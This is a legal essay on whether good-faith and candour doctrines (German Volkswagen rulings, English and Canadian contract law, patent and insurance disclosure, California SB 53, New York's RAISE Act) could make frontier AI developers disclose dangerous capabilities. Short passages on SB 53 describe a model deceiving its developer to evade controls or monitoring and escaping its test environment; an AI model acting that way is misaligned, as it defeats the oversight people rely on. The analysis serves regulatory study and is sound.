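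The law presumes that people act in good faith. If the administration wants to impose a penalty without offering a chance to correct the mistake, it has to prove fraud or bad faith, which the law defines as deliberately disregarding a rule. This is subjective good faith, so a company that doesn't know it is breaking a rule keeps the protection, even if it could easily have checked.

The legislature made four exceptions. The protection does not cover penalties that EU law requires, penalties set by a contract, or penalties that regulatory authorities impose on the professionals they supervise. It also does not cover breaches of rules that directly protect public health, the environment, or the safety of people and property.

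A frontier developer would have trouble avoiding these exceptions. A rule on reporting dangerous capabilities would probably count as a safety rule, and a French penalty that implemented the EU's AI Act would fall under the exception for EU law. The exceptions also make sense. The state can recover money it loses to a mistake on a housing-benefit form, but a mistake about whether a model can attack a power grid may not be reversible, so it would be odd to excuse every company's first failure to report. The reward for people who come forward before anyone catches them is the part worth borrowing.

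These public-law provisions would be most useful against a developer that holds something the state can take back, such as a licence, a subsidy or an exemption. They would be much less useful against a developer that needs nothing from the state, because an authority generally needs a specific statute to fine anyone, and the broad good-faith articles do not provide one.

### Volkswagen and the used Sharan

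In January 2014, a man in Germany paid a dealer €31,490 for a used Volkswagen Sharan. Its EA189 diesel engine had software that recognised the official emissions test. During the test, the software switched the engine to a mode that recirculated more exhaust gas and produced less nitrogen oxide than in normal driving. The engine met the legal limits only in that mode, but the Federal Motor Transport Authority approved the model based on the test results.

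In September 2015, Volkswagen admitted using the software, and the following month the authority ordered the company to remove it. The owner had his car's software updated in February 2017 and asked Volkswagen for his money back that September.

The buyer had no contract with Volkswagen. Otte-Gräbener (2020), in *„Abgasskandal“-Entscheidungen des BGH*, explains that buyers usually sued the manufacturer because claims against the dealer expire quickly. The main German rule on negligence protects people's bodies and property but generally not their finances. That left section 826 of the Civil Code, which requires anyone who intentionally harms another person in a way that offends good morals to pay compensation. Unlike the duty of good faith in section 242, it applies between strangers.

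A regional court rejected the claim, but the appeal court in Koblenz awarded him €25,616.10 in exchange for the car, after deducting €5,873.90 for the 52,229 kilometres he had driven. Germany's Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof) confirmed that award on 25 May 2020 in *Urteil VI ZR 252/19*, which became the leading judgment on the scandal.

### How a lie to the regulator became a wrong to the buyer

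The court found Volkswagen's conduct reprehensible because the company had made a strategic decision to obtain its approvals by deceiving the authority, and had then sold vehicles with this engine for years, more than a million of them in Germany. It had been indifferent to the buyers' possible losses and to the rules protecting public health. The court found nothing immoral in the company's wish to build cars more cheaply and make more profit.

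Volkswagen had aimed its deception at the authority, and the buyer had probably never thought about type approval. But the Bundesgerichtshof reasoned that manufacturers know far more than buyers about how their cars work, and that buyers cannot check emissions themselves. Buyers have to trust that the manufacturer has followed the law, and the approval procedure entitles them to do so. Because Volkswagen had deliberately exploited that trust, the court treated its conduct as equivalent to deceiving the buyers directly.

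This reasoning could extend beyond cars to AI. People who use a powerful AI model, or depend on an organisation that does, cannot test it for dangerous capabilities, so they too rely on someone else to check. If a developer obtained official approval by faking test results, a German court would have a precedent for treating customers as victims of the deception, even if they had never read anything the company wrote.

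Volkswagen argued that it had no duty to tell buyers about the software. The court said it did not need to decide this, because the company had actively and deliberately deceived the authority. The court also distinguished an earlier case in which a managing director had only failed to act. A developer that never lied and only omitted a test nobody had asked about would have a much better defence than Volkswagen did.

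The court was more helpful on proof. The buyer had to show that someone senior enough to represent the company knew about the scheme, which is very hard to do from outside. He pointed to the scale of the decision and the risks it created for the whole group. Volkswagen answered that its investigation had so far found no evidence that any board member was involved. This was not enough, because once an outsider has produced reasonable grounds for suspicion, the company has to explain what it investigated and found. Volkswagen had not even described who was responsible for what, or who reported to whom. If a company does not give a proper answer, the court can treat the allegation as admitted.

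The buyer did not have to prove that the car was worth less than he had paid. His loss was the purchase itself, because no sensible person would buy a car that the authorities might take off the road. The later software update did not undo that loss, since he had still made a purchase he did not want. He had to accept a deduction for his use of the car, because German law does not award damages to punish.

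### The legal value of coming clean

Two months later, in *Betrug und vorsätzliche sittenwidrige Schädigung des Käufers eines vom sog. Abgasskandal betroffenen* (2020), the Bundesgerichtshof ruled against a man who had bought a used Volkswagen Touran for €13,600 in August 2016. The case involved the same type of engine and the same history of deception.

The difference was Volkswagen's conduct in the meantime. On 22 September 2015, it announced "irregularities" in the software of about eleven million vehicles worldwide. It then worked with the authority on a remedy, informed its dealers, developed a software update, and set up a website where anyone with a vehicle's identification number could check whether it was affected.

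Lower courts had disagreed about whether to assess Volkswagen's conduct as of the time it put the car on the market or the time the claimant bought it. The Federal Court of Justice held that a judge must consider everything the company did until the claimant suffered a loss. By August 2016, Volkswagen had replaced its strategy of deception with one of disclosing and fixing the problem. Buyers in general could no longer assume that these cars complied with the law, so Volkswagen was no longer exploiting their trust. It made no difference whether this claimant had followed the news.

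The Bundesgerichtshof accepted that Volkswagen's disclosure was flawed. The company spoke up only after the manipulation had come to light, denied that the software was illegal, denied deliberate manipulation, and could have done more to inform people. Most of the publicity came from journalists. Volkswagen also issued its statement under a securities law that requires listed companies to publish price-sensitive news, rather than volunteering it. The court nevertheless thought the disclosure was enough, because avoiding liability under section 826 does not require morally flawless behaviour. In the court's *Haftung eines Fahrzeugherstellers auf Schadenersatz bei Einbau unzulässiger Abschalteinrichtungen* (2024), the section 826 claim of someone who had bought a car in October 2017 failed for the same reason.

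Disclosure therefore has considerable legal value, but only against claims from later buyers. The man who bought the Sharan in 2014 kept his claim. If a company expects to be found out, it should disclose early, because every further sale could create another claim. It has less reason to disclose if it expects to get away with it. For a company that has already sold 100,000 affected cars, a confession protects against claims from future buyers but also tells 100,000 existing customers that they can sue. The July judgment does not reduce those older claims. To encourage early disclosure, the law would have to reduce them or make concealment much more expensive.

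The protection might also work differently for an AI developer. A car buyer who hears about a defective engine can choose another car, but if a developer announces that its model can break into hospital networks, the patients can do very little about it. If the developer tells only the regulator, as some secrecy may require, it stops deceiving the authority but leaves the public as trusting as before, and the court's reasons for excusing Volkswagen depended on the company having changed what both the authority and the public believed.

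### Why section 826 demands more than good faith

The July judgment shows that conduct can fall short of good faith without being immoral. Calling a device built to defeat an emissions test an "irregularity" is not very candid, but it was acceptable under section 826. If a seller with a duty to inform described a defect to a buyer in those terms, a court might well find that he had breached that duty.

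In its May judgment, the Bundesgerichtshof explained that breaching a duty and causing a financial loss is generally not enough. The conduct must be especially reprehensible, and reprehensible in relation to the claimant. The wrongdoer must also have acted with intent. He need not know who or how many people will be harmed, but he must at least have foreseen the kind of harm and accepted it. If he did not foresee it but should have, he was only negligent, even if the facts were obvious.

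A developer that never tested its model for a dangerous capability might breach a duty to inform like the one in *Bail*, which extends to presumed knowledge. But it would probably not be liable under section 826 unless its managers had suspected the danger and decided to accept it. The threshold is higher because section 826 makes a person liable for purely financial losses to a potentially unlimited number of strangers. With a lower threshold, every careless statement to a regulator could produce thousands of lawsuits.

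The Volkswagen judgments are also about buyers. They cite the exposure of other people to extra nitrogen oxides as evidence of the company's ruthlessness, but those people were not the claimants. A hospital patient harmed by criminals using an AI model would be in a similar position to them. If she were physically injured, she might not need section 826, because German law already protects people against negligent bodily injury. But she would have to show that the developer owed her a duty to prevent what the criminals did and that its failure caused her injury. Evidence that the developer deceived a regulator would help to show how it behaved, but it would not settle either point.

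### When carelessness is enough

Buyers later gained an easier way to claim compensation, though a less generous one. Under section 823(2) of the Civil Code, anyone who breaks a statute intended to protect other people must compensate them, even if the breach was only negligent. In 2020 the Federal Court of Justice initially refused to apply this section to the emissions scandal. It thought the EU's vehicle rules existed mainly for purposes such as road safety and clean air, and did not protect buyers from unwanted purchases.

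In March 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that those rules also protect individual buyers. Three months later, the Bundesgerichtshof's *Schadensersatzanspruch gegen Fahrzeughersteller bei Kauf eines Fahrzeugs mit unzulässiger Abschalteinrichtung* (2023) allowed buyers to claim for the value a car had lost because of an unlawful device. They cannot undo the purchase, as they could after intentional wrongdoing, because the court considered carelessness less serious. PwC's *Mehr Durchblick beim Thermofenster* puts the compensation at 5 to 15 per cent of the price. For a car that cost €31,490, that would be roughly €1,600 to €4,700, compared with the €25,616 that the Sharan's owner received for returning his.

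Manufacturers argued that they could not be liable for a device in a vehicle that the authority had approved. The Bundesgerichtshof rejected this, partly because an approval covers only what the manufacturer has described to the authority. The Court of Justice of the European Union took a similar view in another Volkswagen case, saying that an approval does not necessarily mean that the authority has agreed that a device is lawful (*A vehicle manufacturer cannot be exempted from its liability for an unlawful*, 2025). National courts may cap compensation at 15 per cent of the price, as long as the amount adequately covers the loss.

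Disclosure can still matter under this easier route. In its *Endurteil v. 16.02.2026*, the OLG Nürnberg, an appeal court, dismissed a claim for lost value in a case that again involved press coverage and a change in the manufacturer's conduct.

Section 823(2) may be a better model for AI than good faith or section 826. It does not require a contract or proof of intent, and a legislature can decide in advance whom a reporting rule protects. If an AI statute made clear that its disclosure duties are partly meant to protect individuals, a German court could award damages to someone harmed by a careless breach, as long as the rule was meant to prevent that kind of harm. If the statute left this open, the courts would have to work it out from the rule's purpose. Volkswagen's customers waited almost eight years after the company's first announcement for the courts to do so.

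## Can the idea work in common-law countries?

Many of the largest AI developers have their headquarters in the United States, where judges have no clause like section 242 of the German Civil Code on which to base a duty to inform. Common-law courts have been slow to recognize good faith in contracts, and have mostly treated it as a ban on deception, which is much narrower than a duty to disclose. Legislatures and regulators in these countries have gone further in particular fields. An inventor applying for an American patent, a British bank and a shipowner buying insurance in London must all volunteer facts that may hurt them. Experience with these duties, some of it bad, is a better guide for AI than contract law.

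### The English refusal

In March 1987 a couple named Miles agreed in principle to sell their photographic processing business in London to two brothers, the Walfords, for £2 million. Mr Miles promised to stop dealing with other buyers if the brothers' bank confirmed it would finance the purchase. The bank confirmed this by letter, but within two weeks the couple pulled out and chose a company connected with their own auditors. The brothers, who thought the business was worth about £3 million, sued for the difference, arguing that the couple had a duty to go on negotiating in good faith.

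The Walford brothers lost in the House of Lords, and *Walford and Others v Miles and Another* (1992) is still the leading English case rejecting a duty to negotiate in good faith. Lord Ackner, with whom the other four judges agreed, called the duty "inherently repugnant to the adversarial position of the parties". He held that each side may pursue its own interest and withdraw for any reason, as long as it makes no misrepresentations. He also thought the duty unworkable, because a seller could never know when he was free to withdraw and a court could not check his motives. The brothers kept £700 for wasted expenses. French law, which requires good faith in negotiations, might have treated them a little better, but it would not have given them the £1 million they sought either.

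English law deals with sharp practice one kind at a time. An advertising agency borrowed 47 photographic transparencies from the Interfoto library and returned them two weeks late. The small print on the delivery note set a late fee of £5 a day for each one, and the library billed the agency £3,783.50. In a case reported in 1989, the Court of Appeal held that anyone relying on such a harsh term must fairly draw the other side's attention to it, and it cut the bill to a reasonable charge. Lord Justice Bingham said that many civil-law countries would reach such results through an overriding principle of good faith, whereas English law had "developed piecemeal solutions in response to demonstrated problems of unfairness".

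Piecemeal solutions work once somebody has demonstrated the problem, but with frontier AI the developer is usually the first to notice a problem and may have good reasons to keep quiet.

### Honesty as an implied term

In *Yam Seng Pte Limited v. International Trade Corporation Limited*, the High Court judge Leggatt (2013) called the traditional English hostility to good faith misplaced. The case concerned a contract to distribute Manchester United perfume in Asia. The English supplier had told its Singaporean distributor that it had signed a licence with the club, when it had only signed a two-page summary of a possible deal. Leggatt pointed out that *Walford* concerned people who were still negotiating. Once people have a contract, he reasoned, a court can read into it whatever reasonable people would have taken for granted. Honesty is the clearest example, because asking for an honesty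 clause would probably sour the deal.

Leggatt's account of honesty covers more than lying. If someone passes on information they believe, knowing that the other side will rely on it, and later discover that it is false, it may be dishonest to stay silent. An evasive answer may be dishonest too. The test is whether reasonable and honest people would find the conduct commercially unacceptable, whatever the party thought of it. For long-term contracts that depend on trust, which lawyers call "relational", Leggatt thought good faith might even require people to volunteer information, but he did not have to decide the point.

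A contractual duty of good faith would help when a developer tells a government customer in March that its model cannot break into a hardened network, learns in May that it can, and says nothing. It would not help a regulator that has no contract with the developer.

Butler (2026), in *Good Faith; Bad Law?*, dates the high point of the English doctrine to 2019. The Post Office had pursued the people who ran its branches, often in the criminal courts, over shortfalls in accounts kept on its faulty Horizon software. In *Bates v Post Office*, Mr Justice Fraser held that the branch operators' contracts were relational, so the Post Office had a duty, among others, not to conceal known faults in Horizon that could cost them money. No other English contract case comes as close to the position of an AI developer, because one side knew its software was unreliable and the other had to depend on it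 without being able to inspect it.

Most claimants since then have failed. In August 2026 Svella, a contractor that had expected far more work from Virgin Media than it got, lost its good-faith claim without a trial. *Another blow to the "relational contract"* (2026), a note from 4 Pump Court, the barristers' chambers that represented Virgin Media, explains that Svella had not identified any gap in the contracts that a duty of good faith was needed to fill. Peters & Peters' *Mind the gap* (2026) says the courts continue to reject such claims. Younesi's *Beyond Relational Contracts* (2026) calls the resulting law fragmented, which seems fair.

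### Canada and the United States

In *Bhasin v. Hrynew* (2014), the Supreme Court of Canada created a narrower duty of honest performance and applied it to every contract in the common-law provinces. A company wanted one of its sales agents to merge his agency into a competitor's. PCK's *SCC Recognizes an Organizing Principle of Good Faith in Contract Law* recounts that the company acted dishonestly in using a clause that let it decline to renew his contract. According to Bennett Jones' *Silence Can Breach the Contractual Duty of Good Faith Honesty*, a party breaks this duty if it lies to or otherwise deliberately misleads the other side about something closely tied to carrying out the contract.

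In *C.M. Callow Inc. v. Zollinger* (2020), the Supreme Court of Canada considered how far the duty of honest performance extends. The managers of some Ottawa condominiums had decided to end a contractor's snow-clearing contract early, as its terms allowed. They let him believe that he was likely to get a renewal, and he spent the summer doing extra work for free. Torys' *O Come, All Ye (Good) Faithful (in Contract)* (2020) reports that eight judges extended the duty to half-truths, omissions and, in some circumstances, silence. vLex's *SCC Affirms Honesty Is The Best Policy In Exercising Contractual Rights* explains that the managers did not have to announce their decision but could not encourage the contractor to believe the contract would continue. McCarthy Tétrault's *Supreme Court of Canada rules on the scope of the duty* adds that the parties cannot exclude the duty altogether.

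A developer that reports every test named in its safety plan but omits an alarming one the plan didn't name has told something close to a half-truth. If it owed that report to a customer under a contract, the customer would have a good argument against it in Canada. It would be much harder to hold a developer liable if it had promised no report and sent none.

American law is broader, at least as written. The Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute that the states have widely adopted for sales of goods and some other dealings, requires good faith in performing and enforcing every contract it covers. It defines good faith as "honesty in fact and the observance of reasonable commercial standards of fair dealing", which combines subjective and objective good faith. Before a 2001 revision, the general definition required only honesty, and the commercial standard applied to merchants selling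 goods.

The American duty of good faith is limited in practice. It does not cover negotiations, it supports no separate claim under the Uniform Commercial Code's official comment, and courts have rarely used it to make anyone volunteer information. Commercial standards also depend partly on what companies in the industry already do. If every AI company keeps its worst test results to itself, a company that does the same can cite the others' practice, and a court would have to find the whole industry unreasonable to rule against it.

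### What happens to good faith when it travels

In 1993 the European Community adopted a directive under which a consumer contract term is unfair if it creates a serious imbalance "contrary to the requirement of good faith". Britain had to write this into its own law, and lawyers argued about whether the transplant would work. In *Legal Irritants*, Teubner (1998) called such a rule an irritant rather than a transplant. A transplanted kidney keeps its function, but he argued that a legal rule moved to a new country disturbs the law and economy around it and changes in meaning in the process.

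In Teubner's account, German companies, banks, unions and trade associations work together over long periods, and the courts used good faith to develop duties of loyalty and information that manage the risks of so much trust. British business relied more on competition, short-term finance and powerful managers, with regulators setting limits from outside, so German-style duties to cooperate would suit few business relationships there. Teubner predicted that British judges would develop good faith case by case, according to the type of relationship, and that it could restrain abuses of private power.

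*Bates* protected small operators from a large institution. In 2025 twenty driving instructors won a case against the regional driving school whose franchise they held, because its managing director had bullied them. Lewis Silkin's *High Court implies good faith obligations in driving school franchise agreements* (2025) reports that the director's conduct entitled them to end their contracts. Butler, who represented the school, says that nobody had accused the director of dishonesty, and that the judge, Freedman, gave considerable weight to the instructors' weak bargaining position. The Court of Appeal has agreed to hear an appeal.

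Other cases fit Teubner's explanation less well. The perfume dispute was between two very experienced businessmen, as was a 2018 case in which Leggatt condemned "furtive and opportunistic" conduct in a joint venture. The United States, which Teubner groups with Britain, has had good faith in its commercial code since the 1950s with little disruption. His prediction about the form English good faith would take has held up better than his explanation. English judges develop most doctrines case by case, and they might have treated this one the same way in a different economy.

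In the Canadian case *Callow*, the majority drew on Quebec's civil-law rules about abuse of rights to explain a common-law duty. Three judges agreed with the result but objected to the borrowing.

If an American AI statute simply required "good faith", the phrase would therefore probably keep its usual meaning in American law, which is honesty plus a limit on flagrant abuse. Some lawyers would read it as a defence, the role it plays in California's SB 53. A legislature that wants companies to volunteer bad news would have to state that duty explicitly in the statute.

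### Candour at the Patent Office

One American regulation expressly requires good faith toward a government agency. A patent examiner normally hears only from the applicant and has limited time to find out whether the invention is new. Under 37 CFR 1.56, known as Rule 56, everyone substantively involved in an application, including the inventor and the lawyers, owes the Patent and Trademark Office a "duty of candor and good faith". They must disclose all information they know to be material to whether the invention deserves a patent, but they do not have to search for more.

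The duty grew out of frauds on the patent office. In the 1920s the Hartford-Empire Company was struggling to patent a method of feeding molten glass into moulds. Its representatives wrote an article praising the method, persuaded the president of a glassworkers' union to sign it as his own, and submitted it to the office, which granted the patent. In 1944 the Supreme Court set aside a judgment that Hartford had won with that patent. A year later the court wrote of an "uncompromising duty" to report possible fraud to the office.

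The sanction was also severe. If a court finds what patent lawyers call inequitable conduct, the whole patent becomes permanently unenforceable, and related patents may become unenforceable too. For years some courts also used a sliding scale, accepting weaker evidence of an intent to deceive when the information was more important. Anyone sued for infringing a patent therefore had a strong incentive to look for an omission. By one estimate from the 1980s, 80 per cent of infringement cases included an accusation of inequitable conduct.

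The duty was meant to help examiners, but applicants were so afraid of breaching it that they overloaded them with documents, sending everything they could find and usually not saying which ones mattered. Cotropia, Lemley and Sampat found in 2013 that examiners rarely used this material to reject claims and relied almost entirely on what they had found themselves.

In 2011 the Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals, narrowed the doctrine in *Therasense v. Becton, Dickinson*. Abbott had wanted a patent on blood-sugar test strips that worked without a protective membrane. One of its older patents described such a membrane as something to use "optionally, but preferably" with live blood. Abbott told the US patent office that experts would have read this as requiring a membrane. It did not mention that it had earlier told the European Patent Office the membrane was optional.

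The majority held that a challenger must separately prove intent to deceive and materiality, both by clear and convincing evidence. To prove intent, the challenger must show that the applicant knew the information was material and deliberately withheld it to deceive, and this must be the single most reasonable explanation of what happened. Information is material if the patent office would have refused the claim had it known about it. Flagrant acts, such as filing a false sworn statement, automatically count as material. The court cited the severity of the penalty, the flood of accusations and defensive disclosure by applicants. Four dissenting judges preferred the office's own, broader standard of materiality and feared that the new test would weaken the incentive to be candid. In 2012 the trial judge applied the stricter test and again found against Abbott.

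Congress also created a procedure that lets patent owners submit omitted information to the patent office and, if they act early enough, avoid the penalty. Applicants continued to submit too many documents after both reforms. In January 2025 the office began charging extra once an applicant has submitted more than 50.

A frontier developer that could be ruined by omitting one test result would behave like those applicants and send the regulator every evaluation log it had. *Therasense* is an imperfect solution for AI, however, because a duty limited to deliberate deception would excuse a company that deliberately avoided learning about problems. Its other test, whether the authority would have decided differently, works only when the authority has a decision to make.

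### What a regulator would expect to hear

British financial regulation has a broader duty with a more flexible sanction. Principle 11 of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) requires firms to deal with their regulators in an open and cooperative way and to disclose anything about the firm "of which that regulator would reasonably expect notice". The test is objective, and the regulator does not have to ask first.

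In early 2010 the insurer Prudential was planning to buy AIA, a large Asian insurance group, for about $35.5 billion. Its supervisors at the Financial Services Authority, the FCA's predecessor, met the company in February and asked about its plans for Asia and for raising capital. Prudential was worried about leaks and did not mention the deal. The supervisors learned of it from the press about two weeks later. In 2013 the authority fined Prudential's main insurance subsidiary £16 million for breaching Principle 11, and fined the parent company £14 million under separate rules for listed companies.

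The purchase had collapsed long before, and the fine did not depend on any customer losing money. The supervisors had lost time to examine a transaction that could have affected the stability of a major insurer. An AI regulator that learns of a dangerous capability from a newspaper would similarly have lost time to examine it.

The FCA can also censure a firm publicly, restrict its business or cancel its permission to operate. In a 2011 case about mis-sold insurance, the High Court rejected the banks' argument and confirmed that the regulator's Principles can require more of firms than its detailed rules do. A company that follows every specific reporting rule may therefore still be in breach of the Principles. But only the regulator can enforce Principle 11, so customers cannot sue a firm for breaching it.

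### Utmost good faith, with a sliding penalty

Insurance is the one large area of English contract law that has long required people to volunteer information. In *Carter v Boehm* (1766), the governor of a fort on Sumatra had insured it against capture, and the French captured it. The insurer argued that the governor had hidden how weak the fort was. Lord Mansfield said that an insurer relies on the customer for facts that only the customer knows. He still found for the governor, partly because an insurer in London could judge the danger of a French attack for himself.

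The Marine Insurance Act 1906 turned this into a duty of "utmost good faith". Customers had to disclose every circumstance that would influence a prudent insurer. If they failed to do so, even innocently, the insurer could cancel the policy from the beginning and pay nothing. As with patents, the penalty did not depend on how serious the fault was.

The Insurance Act 2015 kept the duty for business customers and changed the remedy. An insurer can still cancel the policy and keep the premium if the customer acted deliberately or recklessly. Otherwise the result depends on what the insurer would have done with the full facts. If it would have refused cover, it can cancel but must return the premium. If it would have insisted on other terms, those terms apply. If it would have charged more, it can reduce the payout in proportion. A company that paid £60,000 when the proper premium was £90,000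 would recover two-thirds of its claim, or £200,000 on a claim of £300,000.

The Act also deals with two problems that the patent rules handle badly. Customers must present information in a reasonably clear and accessible way, so they cannot hide a bad fact among a large number of documents. They must also disclose what a reasonable search would have revealed, so a company gains nothing by failing to ask its own engineers.

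English insurance law already applies to some AI companies. A developer that buys liability cover under it must tell its insurer about material risks, which could well include a dangerous capability. The insurer has no general duty to pass that information on.

### Fiduciary duties towards users

None of these regimes lets a developer's users enforce a duty against it themselves, but fiduciary law might. It imposes the common law's strongest disclosure obligations, and Lange argues that the developers of some AI assistants already meet its conditions.

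To be a fiduciary, a developer must have undertaken to act for the user as well as having power over the user's interests. Employers, for example, have power over their staff without being fiduciaries. Lange thinks a developer can give this undertaking through the way it designs the product. He considers what the assistant is for, how much personal information it draws out, and how long people are meant to use it, so a companion app is a stronger case than a tool for a single session. A developer may still be a fiduciary if its terms of service deny any such undertaking, because these denials are often not decisive in fiduciary law.

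The duty of loyalty would then be strict. A trustee who puts trust money into her own venture is in breach even if the venture succeeds, because her judgement was compromised. In Lange's view, a developer that trains an assistant to keep people engaged has a similar conflict of interest, whether or not anyone has come to harm, and would have to remove the conflict, insulate its decisions from it, or stop. This would be demanding for an industry that measures engagement closely, and a court might well hesitate to treat a chatbot's friendly manner as an undertaking.

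The argument does not extend to the public. If criminals use a model to steal a hospital patient's records, the model's developer has given that patient no undertaking, and the patient has never relied on the developer. Loyalty also means putting the beneficiary first, and a developer cannot put everyone first. A user may want a model that finds weaknesses in any network, while the hospital wants one that refuses. Lange leaves even conflicts between users for later work. The argument does not cover regulators either, because a regulator has its own powers and does not entrust its interests to the company. A duty to disclose to the public or to regulators would need a statute, and in the United States free-speech law may limit what a statute can make a company say in public.

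### What AI developers lack

Patent applicants, banks and insurance customers all want something that the other side can refuse or take away. American law has no general licence for frontier models. Americans for Responsible Innovation described the government blocking releases on unspecified criteria. Companies then have something to lose but don't know which facts bear on the decision, so they face the pressure of a licensing system with little of its guidance.

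The Patent Office, the FCA and the insurer are also obvious recipients of disclosures, and they have staff to read them. Nobody has that job when the duty is owed to "the public". There is also no natural test of which information matters. Information matters to a patent examiner if it affects whether the claim should still succeed, and to an underwriter if it affects the premium. When a developer can release its model without approval, nobody has a comparable decision to make.

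Principle 11 would transfer most easily because it rests on a continuing relationship with a supervisor and covers facts that no rule has named. It also carries penalties short of closure. But banks have had decades to learn, through guidance and enforcement, what their supervisors expect to hear. A new AI regulator would need to publish examples early, covering near misses as well as disasters, and say how it wanted companies to summarise them. Otherwise developers would have to guess what to report and might send everything, as patent applicants did when they had to guess under threat of a severe penalty.

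## What do AI laws and pledges already say about good faith and candour?

The phrase "good faith" appears in several AI laws and official documents, but it usually protects the developer. In California it excuses some false statements, and in the EU it is a reason for leniency towards companies that need time to comply. Brazil's AI bill and a set of Chinese rules call for companies to act in good faith, but the bill is not yet law and the Chinese rules set no fine for breaching their good-faith article. Developers' obligations to be candid come from narrower rules on reports, deadlines and misleading statements.

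### California's ban on misleading statements

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It applies to companies that use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model, according to the text in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The act places heavier duties on "large" developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

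A large developer must publish and follow a safety plan, which the Act calls a frontier AI framework. When it releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary, normally every three months, of the risks from its internal use of its models.

"Catastrophic risk" is defined narrowly. It means a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or destroys more than $1 billion in property. In that incident, the model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escape the control of its developer or user, or carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight. If a criminal gang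 directs a model step by step through an attack on a hospital's computers, the attack probably falls outside the definition, even if it seriously injures more than 50 patients.

Section 22757.12(e) prohibits every frontier developer from making materially false or misleading statements about these risks or how it manages them. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they are following their own safety plans. Neither prohibition covers a statement that was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances".

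This exception requires the developer to show both good faith and reasonableness. Good faith here is subjective and means an honest belief, while reasonableness is judged objectively. Suppose an executive announces that her company's new model cannot help anyone make a biological weapon. She believes it, but she has not read a memo in which two of the company's own scientists warned that the test of the model was too easy. Her honesty would not be enough, because a reasonable company would have dealt with the memo before making the announcement. A company that avoids bad news therefore can't easily use the exception.

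The ban's main limit is that it applies only to statements. A developer that discovers a dangerous capability after publishing an accurate report has said nothing false, and the Act imposes no general duty to correct earlier statements. It is less clear whether a developer may omit an alarming result from a hacking test because its published plan did not name that test. SB 53 requires a summary only of the assessments the plan calls for. If the company's report claims that the model has no serious hacking ability, the claim is misleading. If the report only lists the planned tests and their results, the state would have to argue that a list that looks complete misleads by omission. That argument is reasonable, but no court appears to have ruled on it.

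### How the exception got into the Act

The good-faith exception was a late addition. An analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53* (2025), dated less than three weeks before the governor signed the bill, lists it among changes meant to address opponents' concerns. Another change cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Lawmakers also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, made risk assessments of internal models confidential, and narrowed some kinds of reportable incidents to those that cause actual harm.

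At least one change went against the companies. An earlier analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection put the threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 100 people. The final figure is 50, which covers more cases.

The good-faith exception probably harmed the public less than the other concessions did. Without it, a developer would risk a penalty for every honest and reasonable mistake, and would publish as little as it could. The restriction to incidents that cause actual harm was much more damaging, because it removed many of the warnings that a regulator could still have acted on.

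SB 53 also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for safety staff who believe in good faith that the company is creating a specific and substantial danger or breaking the Act. An employee with such a belief is entitled to use the channel even if she turns out to be wrong. But to have legal protection when she goes to the state's Attorney General, she needs "reasonable cause" for her belief, which is a more objective standard.

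### Which incidents California hears about

SB 53 obliges developers to report four classes of "critical safety incident":

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), changes them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury;
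- a model deceives its developer in order to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

A developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report to the Office must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a brief description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model.

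Only the fourth class covers near misses. If a foreign intelligence service copies the weights of a model that can attack power grids, the theft is not reportable under the first class until somebody is hurt. The fourth class may apply if a model deceives its developer while leaving its test environment and breaking into another company's systems. If the model instead used a connection that someone had left open, the developer may have nothing to report, even though the break-in could be just as dangerous.

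The part of the Act that protects employees defines a critical safety incident slightly more broadly than the part that binds the company. It also covers cases where someone steals or alters a model's weights and causes only property damage.

The public learns even less than the state does. Incident reports are exempt from California's public-records law, and the Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymised, aggregated information, once a year from January 2027. Companies may also redact the documents they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted versions for five years.

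A large developer that breaks these rules faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents and avoid misleading statements, but the Act sets no civil penalty for those that don't.

Governor Gavin Newsom has in effect conceded that the list of incidents is too short. In the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), signed on 18 September, he asked officials to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws, including a wider definition of critical safety incident. The new definition would cover various losses of control, including the kinds that large developers had recently reported. He also asked about putting independent verifiers inside the laboratories, having them check the companies' filings, and requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models.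 The order did not amend SB 53, since only the legislature can do that.

The recommendations came out two months later. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced proposals to expand incident reporting, set baseline standards for all AI companies, and let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Independent testing would cover training, development and deployment. These measures would make the state rely less on each company's honesty, but they are still proposals. For now, the four classes in SB 53 define what developers must report.

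### New York starts the clock earlier

New York's counterpart is the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate, 2026). It has a revision dated 3 April 2026 and takes effect on 1 January 2027, so no developer has had to comply with it yet. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff written before that revision, describes the Act as much like SB 53 but with faster reporting and more detailed safety plans.

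Developers in New York will have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. According to the New York State Senate's text, the 72 hours begin when a developer either determines that an incident has happened or learns enough facts to reasonably believe that one has. California's 15 days begin when a developer discovers the incident, but the Act does not define "discovering".

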